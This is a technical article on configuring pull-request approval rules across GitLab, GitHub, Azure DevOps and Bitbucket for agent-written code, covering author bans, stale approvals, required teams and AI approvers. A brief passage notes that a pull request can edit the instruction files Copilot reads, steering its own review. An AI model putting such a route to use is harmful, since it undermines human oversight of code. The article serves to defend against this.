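Neither Bitbucket product has a built-in rule that stops committers or pushers from approving. The default merge checks that Atlassian lists for Data Center cover the number of approvals, approval by all reviewers, successful builds, unfinished tasks and requests for changes. Atlassian's *Merge checks comparison between Bitbucket server vs Bitbucket cloud* matches the self-hosted product's checks with their Cloud equivalents, and none of them concerns who committed or pushed. On either product, Lee can push a fix and immediately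 approve it, so a team that relies only on the built-in checks has to require an extra approval to make up for Lee's.

An organization can add the rule itself. On Bitbucket Data Center, system administrators can install more merge checks from Atlassian's marketplace, and a customer can write a plugin that could compare the approvers with the committers. Bitbucket Cloud also supports custom merge checks, though a team would have to confirm that a check can read all the data it needs. In both cases the organization has to maintain a security control, including all the difficult cases GitLab has had with rebases and signed commits. This is reasonable for a large company with a platform team, but a small one would do better to require more approvals.

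### Voiding approvals when the code changes

All the rules so far restrict who may approve a change. A rule that cancels stale approvals must also determine whether the code has really changed since it was approved, which is difficult. If every rebase cancels every approval, reviewers have to keep re-approving the same code and soon stop reading it, but too lenient a rule can let an old approval cover new code.

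By default, GitLab removes all approvals when someone adds changes to a pull request. It detects changes with `git patch-id`, a Git command that computes a fingerprint from the edits, regardless of which commits contain them. After each push, GitLab compares the new fingerprint with the previous one to decide whether to reset the approvals. A rebase that leaves the edits unchanged produces the same fingerprint, so the approvals can stay. Lee's fix changes the fingerprint, so Mina has to approve again.

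An administrator can also keep all approvals, or remove only those of Code Owners (people a project names as responsible for particular files) when somebody changes their files. The Code Owners option saves work on large pull requests, but it is too weak for a strict policy because Mina's approval would remain after a fix in any file she doesn't own.

On GitHub, resetting approvals when the code changes is optional. With "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed" on, GitHub saves the diff, the comparison between old and new code, at each approval and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. Pushing commits, clicking "Update branch" or merging a related pull request into the target branch can all cause this.

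The last of these follows from GitHub measuring a pull request's diff from the merge base, the most recent commit that its branch and the target branch share. Suppose the agent started from a branch of Lee's that had not yet been merged into "main". When Lee's branch merges, the merge base moves forward, and the agent's pull request may show different edits even though nobody has pushed to it. Mina approved the old diff, so GitHub requires a new approval. It also requires one in this situation if only the most-recent-push setting is on.

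When GitHub announced this rule, it said that approvals would survive most merge base changes that add nothing new. At the same time, it closed two related gaps. On branches with these protections, GitHub now rejects a manually created merge commit unless its contents match the merge GitHub would have produced. An approval also now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. Previously, GitHub combined approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit.

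GitHub advises that dismissal is the safer of the two settings against hijacking, because it removes all outdated approvals. In a repository that requires three approvals, the most-recent-push setting can count two approvals of an outdated version, so that only the third reviewer has seen the final code. With dismissal, all three reviewers have to look again.

But dismissal alone doesn't stop Lee from pushing a fix, which removes Mina's approval, and then approving the change. A strict policy needs both settings, which a GitHub administrator can turn on together. Every required approval must then be for the final version, and at least one must come from someone other than the last person to push.

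In Azure DevOps, "Reset all approval votes" removes approvals when the source branch changes but keeps votes to reject or wait. "Reset all code reviewer votes" removes those too. The narrower reset is the better control. If Mina rejected the change because it leaks customer data, her rejection should remain after the next push, even if that push fixes the leak. The wider reset removes her rejection, so the pull request could complete with another reviewer's approval. The kept votes block completion only if the administrator leaves "Allow completion even if some reviewers vote to wait or reject" off.

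Microsoft says both resets follow any change to the source branch and mentions no exception for an unchanged diff, so Azure DevOps probably cancels approvals after a clean rebase, whereas GitLab would keep them. For administrators who script their settings, Microsoft's command-line tool has a parameter for resetting votes, which the sample command sets to false, but none for banning the most recent pusher from approving or for approval by iteration. Microsoft (2026) uses the Azure DevOps and GitHub REST APIs to find and correct policies across hundreds of thousands of its own repositories, because manually managed settings drift over time.

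Bitbucket Cloud keeps approvals by default when the source branch changes. The setting "Reset approvals when the source branch is modified" requires the Premium plan, but Atlassian lists "Reset requested changes when the source branch is modified" as available on every plan. A team on a cheaper plan can therefore have Bitbucket clear a reviewer's request for changes after a push, but not a reviewer's approval. The reverse would be more secure, so such a team is safer leaving the reset of requested changes off.

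Bitbucket Premium originally reset approvals even when someone had only reworded a commit message or brought the branch up to date. Atlassian's *We are introducing a new premium merge condition in the repository settings* announced an option to keep approvals if the diff is unchanged. Bitbucket Data Center resets approvals through a plugin called Auto Unapprove, which by default compares patch IDs, as GitLab does. According to Atlassian, calculating them can be slow on large changes, and the plugin resets the approvals if it takes more than 20 seconds. This is the right way for the check to fail, because it only leads to a repeated review.

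Resets can also be badly timed. Atlassian's *Improve PR approval functionality on the UI and REST API* describes a reviewer who approves just as somebody else pushes, and who will probably miss the new files. Agents make this more likely because they can push at any hour and several times in a row. GitLab warns of a similar problem with automated approvals, which can be reset if they are made before GitLab has finished processing new commits. The simplest precaution for human reviewers is to wait until the agent has stopped working before approving. GitHub also recommends sending review comments to Copilot in a batch, which should reduce how often reviewers have to approve again.

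### Three pushes and one approval

The rules are easiest to compare using one example. In a repository that requires one approval, Dana asks an agent for a change, and the agent pushes it and opens the pull request. Lee pushes a fix. Dana then asks the agent to tidy up, and the agent pushes again.

In this table, the agent is Copilot on GitHub, uses composite identity on GitLab, and has its own account on Azure DevOps and Bitbucket. The author rules have their strict settings, and only the named setting is turned on in each row. Dana and Lee approve after the third push. Mina's column also shows whether her approval would still be enough if she gave it before Lee's fix.

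| Platform and setting | Dana | Lee | Mina |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, committer rule on, approvals removed on change | No, she is author and committer | No, Lee is a committer | Yes, after the third push |
| GitLab, committer rule off, approvals removed on change | No, she is the author | Yes, committers may approve | Yes, after the third push |
| GitHub, approval of the most recent push | No, she is the requester | Yes, Copilot pushed last | Yes, after the third push |
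| GitHub, dismissal of stale approvals | No, she is the requester | Yes, dismissal excludes nobody | Yes, after the third push |
| Azure DevOps, most-recent-pusher ban | Probably, the agent is author and latest pusher | Yes, the agent pushed last | Yes, even from before the fix |
| Azure DevOps, approval on the last iteration | Probably, the agent is the author | Yes, the setting excludes nobody | Yes, after the third push |
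| Azure DevOps, approval on every iteration | Probably, she pushed nothing | No, nobody else approved the fix | Yes, after the third push |
| Azure DevOps, either vote reset | Probably, the agent is the author | Yes, Lee may vote again | Yes, after the third push |
| Bitbucket Cloud Premium, approvals reset on change | Yes, the bot is the author | Yes, Bitbucket has no committer rule | Yes, after the third push |
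| Bitbucket Data Center, Auto Unapprove | Yes, the bot is the author | Yes, Bitbucket has no committer rule | Yes, after the third push |

Mina can approve on every platform because she neither requested the change nor edited it. Only GitLab's committer rule makes her approval necessary. Azure DevOps's rule requiring approval on every iteration stops Lee from approving, but probably not Dana. GitHub stops Dana but lets Lee approve.

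If Lee had pushed last, GitHub's most-recent-push setting and Azure DevOps's most-recent-pusher ban would both have ruled out Lee's approval. The agent's later tidying makes Lee eligible again, even though the tidying may have been unrelated to Lee's fix. On GitLab, the order of the pushes doesn't matter.

The result also depends on who asked for the last push. If Lee had told the agent to tidy up, GitLab would have named Lee as the committer of those commits too, and Lee would still be excluded from approving. On GitHub, Lee could still approve Copilot's work, because the requester rule covers only Dana.

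If no setting excludes Lee from approving, the team has to require more approvals. On GitHub, two are enough because Lee can supply only one. Azure DevOps and Bitbucket need three because Dana and Lee could supply two. Each additional colleague who pushes a fix raises the number needed by one, so this approach is workable for a pull request with one helper but poor for a branch that half the team has edited.

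### When too many people have helped

The committer rule can leave such branches with no eligible approver. In GitLab's *Set "Prevent approvals by commit author" option per branch*, a user described a long-lived branch that the team could not merge because every eligible approver had committed to it. GitLab applies the rule to a whole project, so the user asked for a way to limit it to certain branches. The available workarounds all weaken the rule. One is to lower the pull request's required approvals to zero, which a strict policy forbids.

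The best argument for a latest-pusher rule, such as GitHub's or Azure DevOps's, is that it lets colleagues fix each other's changes while still requiring approval from somebody other than the last pusher. Under a committer rule, a reviewer who notices a typo has to choose between fixing it and remaining able to approve. Many will leave a comment and wait, and some will let the typo go. A latest-pusher rule gives up little protection when colleagues read each other's work.

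Agents weaken that argument in two ways. The last pusher may now be an agent, so the rule may not exclude anyone whose approval matters. Reviewers also no longer need to push a fix themselves to get one quickly. Lee can describe the bug in a comment, and Dana can have the agent fix it within minutes. Lee has only done a reviewer's usual work, and can still approve the change under GitLab's rule because Dana started the agent. If Lee starts the agent instead, GitLab counts Lee as a committer. The distinction is a little artificial, since a detailed enough comment is nearly a prompt, but teams can follow it without measuring how much each person contributed.

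GitHub says a reviewer who wants more than a small fix can ask Copilot to open a separate pull request. By default, Copilot pushes its changes to the existing branch, which can void approvals and make Copilot the latest pusher. With a separate pull request, the reviewer becomes the requester of that work, so GitHub does not count the reviewer's approval of it. The original pull request keeps its approvals until the new one is merged into the original branch.

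For agent-written changes on GitLab, the committer rule is worth the inconvenience, particularly if the team is large enough for one or two reviewers to avoid changing the code. On Azure DevOps, the closest substitute is to require approval on every iteration. On GitHub, administrators should turn on both settings and require at least two approvals, because even together the settings don't stop a colleague from approving the change if their own fix came before the agent's last push.

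## Requiring approval from particular roles and teams

Requiring more approvals adds reviewers, but they may know little about the code. If an agent changes how customers log in, two front-end developers can satisfy a rule that requires two approvals. A company that wants a security engineer to review such a change has to specify who must approve it, as well as how many approvals it needs.

An approval rule can specify named people, a team or a permission level. A rule that names only one person blocks every merge while that person is on holiday. A team rule keeps working as long as somebody maintains the member list. A permission level, such as GitLab's Maintainer role, reflects how much the organization trusts someone with a project, but it is a poor guide to whether they know about security.

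| Platform | Named people | Team | Permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Premium | Yes | Yes | No separate setting |
| GitLab Ultimate | Yes | Yes | Yes, in approval policies |
| GitHub | As code owners | Yes, up to 15 teams | Write permission for every counting approval |
| Azure DevOps | Yes, and all of them must approve | Yes | No separate setting |
| Bitbucket Cloud | As default reviewers | Only with a custom check | No separate setting |
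| Bitbucket Data Center | As default reviewers | As default reviewers | No separate setting |

### GitLab's groups and roles

On GitLab Premium and Ultimate, an approval rule consists of a required number of approvals and a list of users or groups who can give them, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*. A project can have several rules, each limited to certain target branches. A rule that requires zero approvals is optional.

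On GitLab, only direct members of a listed group can approve. Members of a group automatically belong to its subgroups, but this inherited membership doesn't count. For example, if a rule names the subgroup `security/appsec`, a head of security who joined only the parent group `security` cannot approve until somebody adds them to the subgroup directly. If the group sits in another part of the company's hierarchy, an administrator may also have to invite it to the project. Otherwise GitLab can list the group's members as eligible approvers but show them a 404 error when they open the pull request.

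Those mistakes block merges, so somebody will notice them. A rule that requires more approvals than it has approvers is harder to spot, because GitLab then counts approvals from anyone else in the project with the Developer role or higher. For example, if a rule requires two approvals from the security team and resignations leave that team with one member, a developer from outside the team can supply the second approval. Keeping at least as many approvers on the list as the rule requires, and preferably a few more, prevents this.

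A new rule also may not apply to pull requests that are already open. GitLab applies it to them only if the project has turned on "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests", which keeps authors from changing the rules on their own pull requests. Even then, GitLab doesn't change rules that somebody had already overridden.

Some approvers, such as managers, don't need to push code. GitLab lets people with the Reporter or Planner role approve without push access if they belong to a group that the administrator has shared with the project and added to an approval rule. The rule must name a specific protected branch, and adding the same people to it individually doesn't work. They also can't satisfy code owner rules, which require at least the Developer role.

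This arrangement suits segregation of duties, because people who can't push can't fix the code themselves and then approve it. Under composite identity, an agent has no more permissions than the person who started it, so an agent started by a Reporter shouldn't be able to push either.

On GitLab, approval rules based on roles require the Ultimate tier. They are part of merge request approval policies, which a company can apply to many projects at once. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* explains that the `role_approvers` field allows approvals only from the exact roles listed. If a policy lists only Developer, a Maintainer's approval doesn't count, even though Maintainers have more permissions. An administrator who wants "Developer or higher" has to list Developer, Maintainer and Owner.

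The field also accepts custom roles that include permission to approve. A company can use a custom role, such as GitLab's example "AppSec Engineer", to require a specialist's approval without creating a group. People with a custom role also satisfy rules for the standard role it is based on. If AppSec Engineer is based on Developer, the same person can satisfy both a rule that requires a Developer and one that requires an AppSec Engineer.

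In a GitLab policy, an administrator sets approval requirements in blocks called `require_approval`, and GitLab pools everyone listed in the same block. If a block lists the security and legal teams and requires two approvals, two people from legal can satisfy it. To require approval from both teams, the administrator has to give each its own block.

### GitHub's required reviewers

GitHub's general requirement counts approvals from anyone with write permission. A separate rule, "Required reviewers", lets an administrator name up to 15 teams and require between 0 and 10 approvals from each, according to GitHub. If the number is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request so its members can see it, but doesn't require their approval.

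Each team can have its own list of file patterns, so a company can require the security team's approval for changes to the login code but not for every change to a style sheet. GitHub reads the patterns in order, and a pattern that starts with an exclamation mark exempts files that an earlier one matched. A broad exemption at the end of the list can therefore remove the requirement from files the company meant to cover. A quick way to check for this is to open a pull request that changes one sensitive file.

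GitHub counts a team member's approval only if the team has write permission, so it has no equivalent of GitLab's approvers without push access. A security engineer who can approve can therefore also push a fix to the agent's branch. If the agent pushes again after that fix, GitHub lets the engineer approve.

The rule is unavailable in repositories owned by individual users, because these have no teams. An organization can use rulesets in its public repositories on any plan, but needs GitHub Team or Enterprise Cloud to use them in private ones.

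GitHub administrators can also require code owners to approve changes to the files they own. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, so required reviewers are the better choice for a company that wants two security engineers to approve.

### Azure DevOps's included reviewers

When an administrator marks the Azure DevOps policy "Automatically included reviewers" as required, Microsoft counts approvals differently for individuals and groups:

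- Every individual on the list must approve.
- At least one member of every group on the list must approve.
- If the list contains only one group, the administrator can set how many of its members must approve.

Listing three security engineers by name means all three must approve, so one absence holds up the merge, whereas listing their group requires only one approval. Before 2019, a company could not require more than one approval from a group, as Hallberg explained when Microsoft introduced that option.

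To require approval from two security engineers and one lawyer, a company has to create a separate policy for each group, because the option to set a number disappears once a policy includes two groups. Like GitHub's rule, each policy can cover the whole repository or only certain files. Microsoft's command-line tool can create these policies but has no parameter for the number of approvals from a group, so administrators have to set that number in the web portal.

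### Bitbucket's default reviewers

Bitbucket Cloud has a merge check called "Minimum number of approvals from default reviewers". Default reviewers are people Bitbucket automatically adds to new pull requests. The check counts approvals from any of them, so it can't require one from security and another from legal.

Bitbucket's list of default reviewers could not include groups when a customer, plussier, asked Atlassian to allow them in *Allow groups for default reviewers* (2024). The customer's security team had to approve security changes, and US-based engineers had to approve export-controlled code. Whenever someone joined or left one of these teams, an administrator had to edit the reviewers of every repository by hand.

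Theodora Boudale of Atlassian suggested using a code owners file, which can name groups, but said that code owners don't count as default reviewers. The customer would therefore have to rely on the general minimum number of approvals, which any reviewer can satisfy. In *Are Codeowners reviewers added as standard approvers or default approvers?*, a thread that Menon (2024) started, another user asked whether Bitbucket could require a code owner's approval before merging. An Atlassian employee pointed to an existing feature request. Atlassian's list of merge checks for Bitbucket Cloud still doesn't include one for groups or code owners.

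Bitbucket Cloud's built-in checks therefore can't require approval from a group. The nearest substitute is to list each security engineer individually as a default reviewer, list nobody else, and require one approval from default reviewers. The drawback, which plussier described, is that somebody has to update the list whenever the team changes. The author of a pull request can remove a reviewer from it, but the check still requires the same number of approvals.

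A code owners file can still bring a change to the security team's attention, but it has to use the group's slug, a simplified form of its name. If the file uses the ordinary name, Bitbucket doesn't assign any of the group's members, according to Atlassian's *CODEOWNERS not working for workspace user groups*.

Companies that have programmers available can build the missing rule as a custom merge check, an app that decides whether a pull request may merge. Atlassian's *Scale your code review with custom merge checks* says the company's own compliance rules required a check that a specific set of reviewers, drawn from an internal system, had reviewed each pull request. Another Atlassian team built a check for enough approvals from code owners.

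Bitbucket Data Center is more flexible without extra code. Atlassian's *Add default reviewers to pull requests* explains that an administrator can make an existing reviewer group the default reviewers and set how many default reviewers must approve. These settings can apply to a whole project or one repository, and to particular source and target branches.

### When one approval satisfies two rules

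Suppose a company wants two approvals, one of them from security. An administrator might create one rule that requires an approval from anyone and another that requires one from the security team. On GitLab, an approval counts toward every rule to which the approver belongs, so a security team member who hasn't worked on the change can satisfy both rules alone.

The general rule has to require the total number of approvals, which is two. Mina's approval then meets the security rule and counts as one of those two, and either Ravi or another security engineer can give the second. If Ravi and another developer approve instead, they meet the general rule, but the pull request still needs a security engineer's approval.

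When one person's approval can count toward several rules, the rules together guarantee only as many different approvers as the highest number required by any single rule. For example, one person who belongs to the security, privacy and database teams can satisfy three rules that each require one approval from one of those teams. The required approvals can be added together to get the minimum number of different approvers only if no approver belongs to more than one team. Within a single rule, GitLab counts each person once, even if the rule lists them both by name and through a group.

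On GitLab Premium, an administrator sets the "All eligible users" rule to two and adds a rule that requires one approval from the security group. On Ultimate, a policy can do the same with separate blocks:

```yaml
actions:
  - type: require_approval
    approvals_required: 2
    role_approvers:
      - developer
      - maintainer
      - owner
  - type: require_approval
    approvals_required: 1
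    group_approvers:
      - example-company/security
```

If Mina has the Reporter role, her approval can't count towards the block for Developers, Maintainers and Owners. The company then needs two approvers besides her.

The best evidence for Bitbucket Cloud comes from a customer who wanted this policy. In *Bitbucket Branch Restrictions*, Dzhordzhilova (2024) set the general minimum to two approvals and the minimum from default reviewers to one, because a default reviewer's approval counts towards both. Atlassian's Boudale recommended the same numbers. Dzhordzhilova also wanted default reviewers to be able to merge without enough approvals, but Boudale warned that giving them write access to the target branch would let them merge with none. A team that wants a strict policy therefore has to withhold that access.

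On GitHub, Mina's approval probably counts towards both the general number and the security team's requirement, because the general number accepts any approval from someone with write permission, which the security team must have. GitHub doesn't explain how it counts such an approval, though. Microsoft doesn't explain this for Azure DevOps either, but it gives an example of an author whose vote counts under one policy and not under another. This suggests that Azure DevOps evaluates each policy separately, in which case Mina's vote can satisfy both.

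| Platform | General requirement | Security requirement | Does Mina's approval count towards both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Premium or Ultimate | "All eligible users" rule, 2 approvals | Rule for the security group, 1 approval | Yes |
| GitHub | Required approvals, 2 | Required reviewers, 1 from the security team | Probably |
| Azure DevOps | Minimum number of reviewers, 2 | Security group as a required reviewer, 1 approval | Probably |
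| Bitbucket Cloud Premium | Minimum approvals, 2 | Minimum from default reviewers, 1, with only security engineers on the list | Yes |
| Bitbucket Data Center | Minimum approvals, 2 | Security reviewer group as default reviewers, 1 approval | Probably |

With these numbers, a wrong guess about the uncertain cases doesn't weaken security. If a platform didn't count Mina's approval towards both requirements, the company would need a third person, which would be inconvenient. Setting both requirements to one is riskier, because Mina's approval alone would probably be enough. An administrator can check by setting both to one in a test repository and seeing whether her approval unlocks the merge.

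### When the security engineer is also the requester

A team rule doesn't check whether the approving team member is independent of the change. If Dana asks an agent to fix a vulnerability, she likely works in security, and her own approval may satisfy the security rule. GitLab prevents this when it records her as the author, and GitHub prevents it for Copilot's pull requests. On Azure DevOps and Bitbucket, if the agent has its own account, Dana could give security's approval and Ravi the other one, without anyone else from security reading the change.

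Requiring two approvals from security closes this gap, because Dana can give only one of them. If the company wants two approvals from people other than Dana, it should then require three in total. Dana might instead be outside security, while Lee, who is in security, has fixed the agent's code. The same numbers work in that case if the platform doesn't count Dana's approval. If it counts both Dana's and Lee's, the total has to be four.

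For a security team of two or three people, this quickly becomes burdensome. The team may do better to agree that members won't approve changes they requested or edited, and to check the record afterward. This is weaker than enforcing the rule with a setting, but a rule that blocks every urgent fix is unlikely to last. On some platforms, service accounts can also belong to approving groups, so the member list has to exclude them to guarantee a human reviewer.

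### Requiring more approvals for agents' changes

Some companies would accept one approval for a colleague's code but want two for an agent's. None of the four platforms documents a built-in rule that makes this distinction. GitHub came closest during Copilot's preview, when some repositories required an extra approval after Copilot's last push.

A customer on GitLab's Ultimate tier has asked for such a rule. The customer requires one approval from someone other than the author, and planned to introduce AI tools that create branches and submit pull requests on their own. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* proposes that administrators list accounts, such as AI agents' service accounts, and require two human approvals for any pull request that contains their commits. Other pull requests would still need one. The page would also show reviewers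 why two approvals were required.

The feature request was still open in March 2026, and GitLab does not appear to have built the feature by August 2026. Its policy documentation from that month includes a rule that covers any pull request, but the rule can filter commits only by whether they have a cryptographic signature.

Checking commit authors is the right approach for GitLab because, under composite identity, only the commits carry the service account's name. A rule that checked the pull request's author would treat the agent's work as Dana's. A related GitLab request is for additional measures when somebody has used a bot's access token, because GitLab can't determine whether the code's author controls the bot. That request concerns independence, whereas the Ultimate customer wants closer scrutiny of the code itself.

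The signature filter is a poor substitute for a filter that identifies agent-written commits. A company could require its developers to sign their commits and demand an extra approval for unsigned ones, hoping that most of these come from agents. But GitLab can sign commits made through its API, and an agent on a developer's laptop may use the developer's key, so agent-written commits could avoid the extra approval. A developer who forgets to sign would trigger it.

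### Rules based on branch names

Two of the products can vary the requirement by the name of the source branch. In Bitbucket Data Center, for example, an administrator could require two approvals from default reviewers for pull requests from branches that match `agent/*`, and one for pull requests from other branches. An agent's work on a branch without that prefix would then need only one approval. Requiring two approvals for pull requests from "Any branch" prevents this.

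GitLab's Ultimate tier allows the opposite arrangement. A policy can require two approvals for every pull request but exempt source branches that match a pattern, such as `people/*`, when they merge into a given target branch. Those branches would still need one approval under the project's ordinary rule. This arrangement is safer because a branch with an unexpected name needs two approvals, and GitLab logs each use of the exception. But a branch name doesn't prove who wrote the code, so a company that must guarantee two approvals for agent-written code would need to leave out the exception.

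GitHub and Azure DevOps let administrators choose which target branches and files an approval rule applies to, but don't document a way to choose source branches. Bitbucket Cloud doesn't document one either for its built-in merge checks, which apply to target branches.

### Custom checks

An organization can get closer to the GitLab customer's rule by writing its own check. On Bitbucket Cloud, the check is an app built on Forge, Atlassian's platform for extensions. An administrator can set it to run when someone pushes code, when a reviewer approves or requests changes, or when someone merges the pull request. It should run at least on merging, so that it covers the pull request's final state.

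Bitbucket sends the app the identifiers of the workspace, repository and pull request, along with the event that triggered the check, according to Atlassian's *Bitbucket custom merge check*. During a merge, it also sends details such as the commit message and merge strategy. The app has to look up everything else, including the author and the approvals. Atlassian's *Build a pull request title validator with custom merge checks* shows an app fetching the pull request through Bitbucket's API. In *How can I get the merge actor*, a developer, Dermendzhiev (2025), reported that such an app could find the pull request's author.

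The app could compare that author with a list of the company's agent accounts. It would require two approvals from people if the author is an agent, and one otherwise. It would then return a pass or a fail, with a message that can explain what is missing. If the app crashes, Atlassian treats the result as a failure, which is the right default for a security check.

If the app compared only the pull request's author, it would miss an agent that adds commits to a colleague's pull request, so it should also check the commit authors. It can identify Dana as the requester only if the company records her name where the app can read it. Teams can run a custom check in a shared workspace on any Bitbucket Cloud plan, but they need Premium to make it compulsory, according to Atlassian's *Set up and use custom merge checks*.

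GitHub and Azure DevOps can also make a merge wait for a result from outside software. On GitHub, a company could build an app that counts approvals on agents' pull requests and reports the result as a required status check. GitHub warns that anyone with write permission can set a status check's result, so the administrator should select the company's app as the only accepted source. Azure DevOps lets external services post a status to a pull request, and a branch policy can require that status.

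### Should authorship decide the number?

The extra approval is most useful where the platform counts the requester's own approval. If the GitLab customer's tools work through an ordinary service account, the requester can give the single non-author approval, so a second human approval guarantees that someone else has agreed. With composite identity, the first approval already comes from someone other than the requester, so a second adds scrutiny but isn't needed for a two-person rule.

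A rule that depends on authorship also applies only to agents with their own accounts. At Bashi AI, agents worked through the lead's login, so a check on author fields would have treated their pull requests as human work. Worse, the rule would encourage developers to run agents under their own names, because pull requests labeled as an agent's work would need two approvals instead of one.

It is often better to base approval rules on which files a change touches than on who wrote it. A mistake in the login code can expose customers' data whether Dana or her agent made it, and nobody can avoid a file-based rule by using a different account. GitHub and Azure DevOps can require the security team's approval for particular files without any custom code, and GitLab can do so through code owners. A company can require two approvals for every change to those files, whoever makes it, and use a separate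 rule for agents only where the platform would otherwise accept the requester's approval as the only one.

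## Service accounts as approvers and as exceptions

A rule that requires two approvals for the login code guarantees two human reviewers only if software can't approve. GitHub and GitLab count some approvals from service accounts, and Azure DevOps and Bitbucket probably do too. An administrator can also exempt a service account from the approval rules, so its changes need no approval.

### Why organizations let software approve

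Platform One, a US Defense Department program that provides shared tools for developing military software, requires a bot among its approvers. Its GitLab "manifest projects" hold the settings for running other software, including the tag that identifies which version to run. After an automated pipeline builds a new version, it has to write the new tag into the manifest project.

Platform One's *Merge Request Approval Rules for Manifest Projects* requires every approval rule in manifest projects to list an account named `sast_bot` as an approver. Platform One's only stated reason is that pipelines otherwise fail to update the tags when they deploy to staging (a rehearsal environment) or make a release. SAST usually stands for static application security testing, which scans source code for vulnerabilities, but Platform One doesn't say that the bot checks these changes.

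Machine approval makes sense here if people have already reviewed the new version's code, because a person approving the tag would have almost nothing left to judge. But where a rule requires only one approval, the bot's approval alone satisfies it, so an organization that copies this arrangement should keep files that need human review in a separate project.

A second motive is the number of changes waiting for review, which has grown with coding agents. According to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026), developers now produce code far faster than their teams can review it. Claude Ship is a set of Anthropic agents that review pull requests on GitHub.

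Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, lists cases where machine approval would help. Someone who works alone on an internal tool may have switched off required approvals because there is nobody to ask. A team spread over three continents can wait a day for approval of a one-line change. If a bot proposes thirty updates a week to a project's dependencies (the outside packages it uses), whoever approves them eventually stops reading them. Cornelißen argues that having a machine read the change is better than having a person approve it unread.

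### GitHub Actions and third-party apps

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running automated jobs. Each job gets a token, and in 2022 a job could use it to approve a pull request. That January, GitHub added a setting to block these approvals because they could take the place of a second person's approval. GitHub left them allowed by default to avoid breaking customers' existing jobs. In May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to cover opening pull requests and renamed it "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests".

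By default, jobs in a new organization can now neither create nor approve pull requests, according to GitHub. OpenSSF's *actions_can_approve_pull_requests* rates the permission as a high-severity risk and still describes it as GitHub's default. That was true in 2022 and may still be true of organizations created then, since GitHub states the new default only for new organizations. Owners of older organizations should check the setting.

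A single checkbox allows jobs to both open and approve pull requests. A company that wants to allow only the first can leave it unchecked and have jobs open pull requests through a GitHub App.

The checkbox applies only to the built-in token, so it doesn't stop an app or a bot user from approving under its own identity. Software can supply required approvals, although GitHub's *About protected branches* describes them as coming from "people with write permissions". Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* confirms that Claude's approval can satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval.

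Claude Approvals is part of Claude Ship and is in public beta for organizations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. It adds a check to each pull request and decides the result from a policy file in the repository. Each rule in the file covers certain paths, sets how many people must approve (the number of "seats") and states whether Claude may approve. If several rules match, the strictest applies. This rule requires two people for every file and limits Claude to comments:

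```yaml
rules:
  - purpose: "Two people approve, and Claude only comments."
    paths: ["**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
```

The author can count toward the required number of people, whereas GitHub's own rule never counts an author's approval. If that number is one, nobody besides the author has to look at the change, and if it is zero, a bot's pull request can merge before any person has seen it. Anthropic also warns that a rule allowing Claude to approve doesn't by itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. An administrator can require the change to pass a review before Claude approves it.

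The check blocks merging only if the administrator has made it a required check on GitHub, and it normally doesn't block merging while the policy is in "observe mode", its trial setting. A company that wants independent human approval should therefore also keep GitHub's own approval rule, with a requirement that only people can meet.

### Copilot's approvals

Since September 2026, every Copilot code review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone has no effect on merging, GitHub explains. Copilot can give a counting approval only if administrators allow it, and they can decide at three levels:

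- **Enterprise:** leave approvals off everywhere, or let each organization decide.
- **Organization:** turn them on or off for all repositories, turn them on for some, or let repository administrators decide.
- **Repository:** turn them on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

The feature is in public preview on all of Copilot's paid plans, from Pro to Enterprise. When someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's". GitHub dismisses human approvals only if the repository is set to dismiss stale approvals, so it's unclear whether Copilot's approval is dismissed when that setting is off. Turning it on removes the doubt. Copilot reviews the new version automatically only if the administrator has also selected "Review new pushes".

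It is unclear whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, and Copilot is the author of those it opens. But according to GitHub, software that requests a Copilot review must name the reviewer as `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`. If GitHub treats that reviewer and the coding agent as different accounts, the author rule may not apply. GitHub tells people who request work from Copilot that "another reviewer" must approve it. This rules out the requester, but it doesn't settle whether Copilot's reviewer qualifies.

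This will come up in ordinary use, because GitHub now lets Copilot automatically review pull requests from its own coding agent. If Copilot's approval counts in a repository that requires only one, Dana's change could merge without any human approval. Leaving Copilot approvals off prevents that. A company that wants to use them can first turn them on in a test repository that requires one approval, have Copilot write and review a change, and see whether GitHub blocks the merge.

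Copilot also doesn't review log files, SVG images or dependency files such as `package.json`, according to GitHub documentation that Cornelißen quotes. This weakens one of Cornelißen's own examples, a pull request that only updates dependencies. It may contain nothing Copilot reads, so Copilot's approval would be no better than that of a person who clicks through without reading. It isn't known whether Copilot would approve such a pull request at all, and Cornelißen suggests testing this. The safe course is to leave dependency files out of the paths Copilot may approve, as Cornelißen also recommends.

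Files that contain instructions for Copilot, including `.github/copilot-instructions.md` and `AGENTS.md`, also need a human team's approval. Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch it is reviewing, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. Requiring approval ensures that a person sees any such change. Anthropic avoids this problem for its approval policy by reading the policy file from the default branch, so a change takes effect only after it merges.

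### GitLab's bots and Duo

Platform One's bot shows that GitLab accepts software as an approver when a rule names it. Software can also become an approver by accident. When a company creates an access token for a group, GitLab also creates a bot user. According to GitLab's *Hide group access token bots from approval rules*, when an approval rule names a group, GitLab lists all the group's direct members as approvers, including these bots.

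The proposal would hide bots from the list by default, because they confuse people looking for someone to ask for approval. Hiding a bot wouldn't necessarily stop it from approving, though. A company that wants human approval should create a subgroup with only people as direct members, name that subgroup in the rule and issue access tokens outside the subgroup.

GitLab's own AI reviewer, Duo Code Review, gives feedback but not approvals. *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, still a GitLab proposal in July 2026, would let an organization count Duo's approval, require it in addition to human approvals, or keep Duo as an adviser, the option GitLab recommends for regulated environments. A weakness of the current system, according to the proposal, is that developers can mark Duo's comments as resolved without fixing anything.

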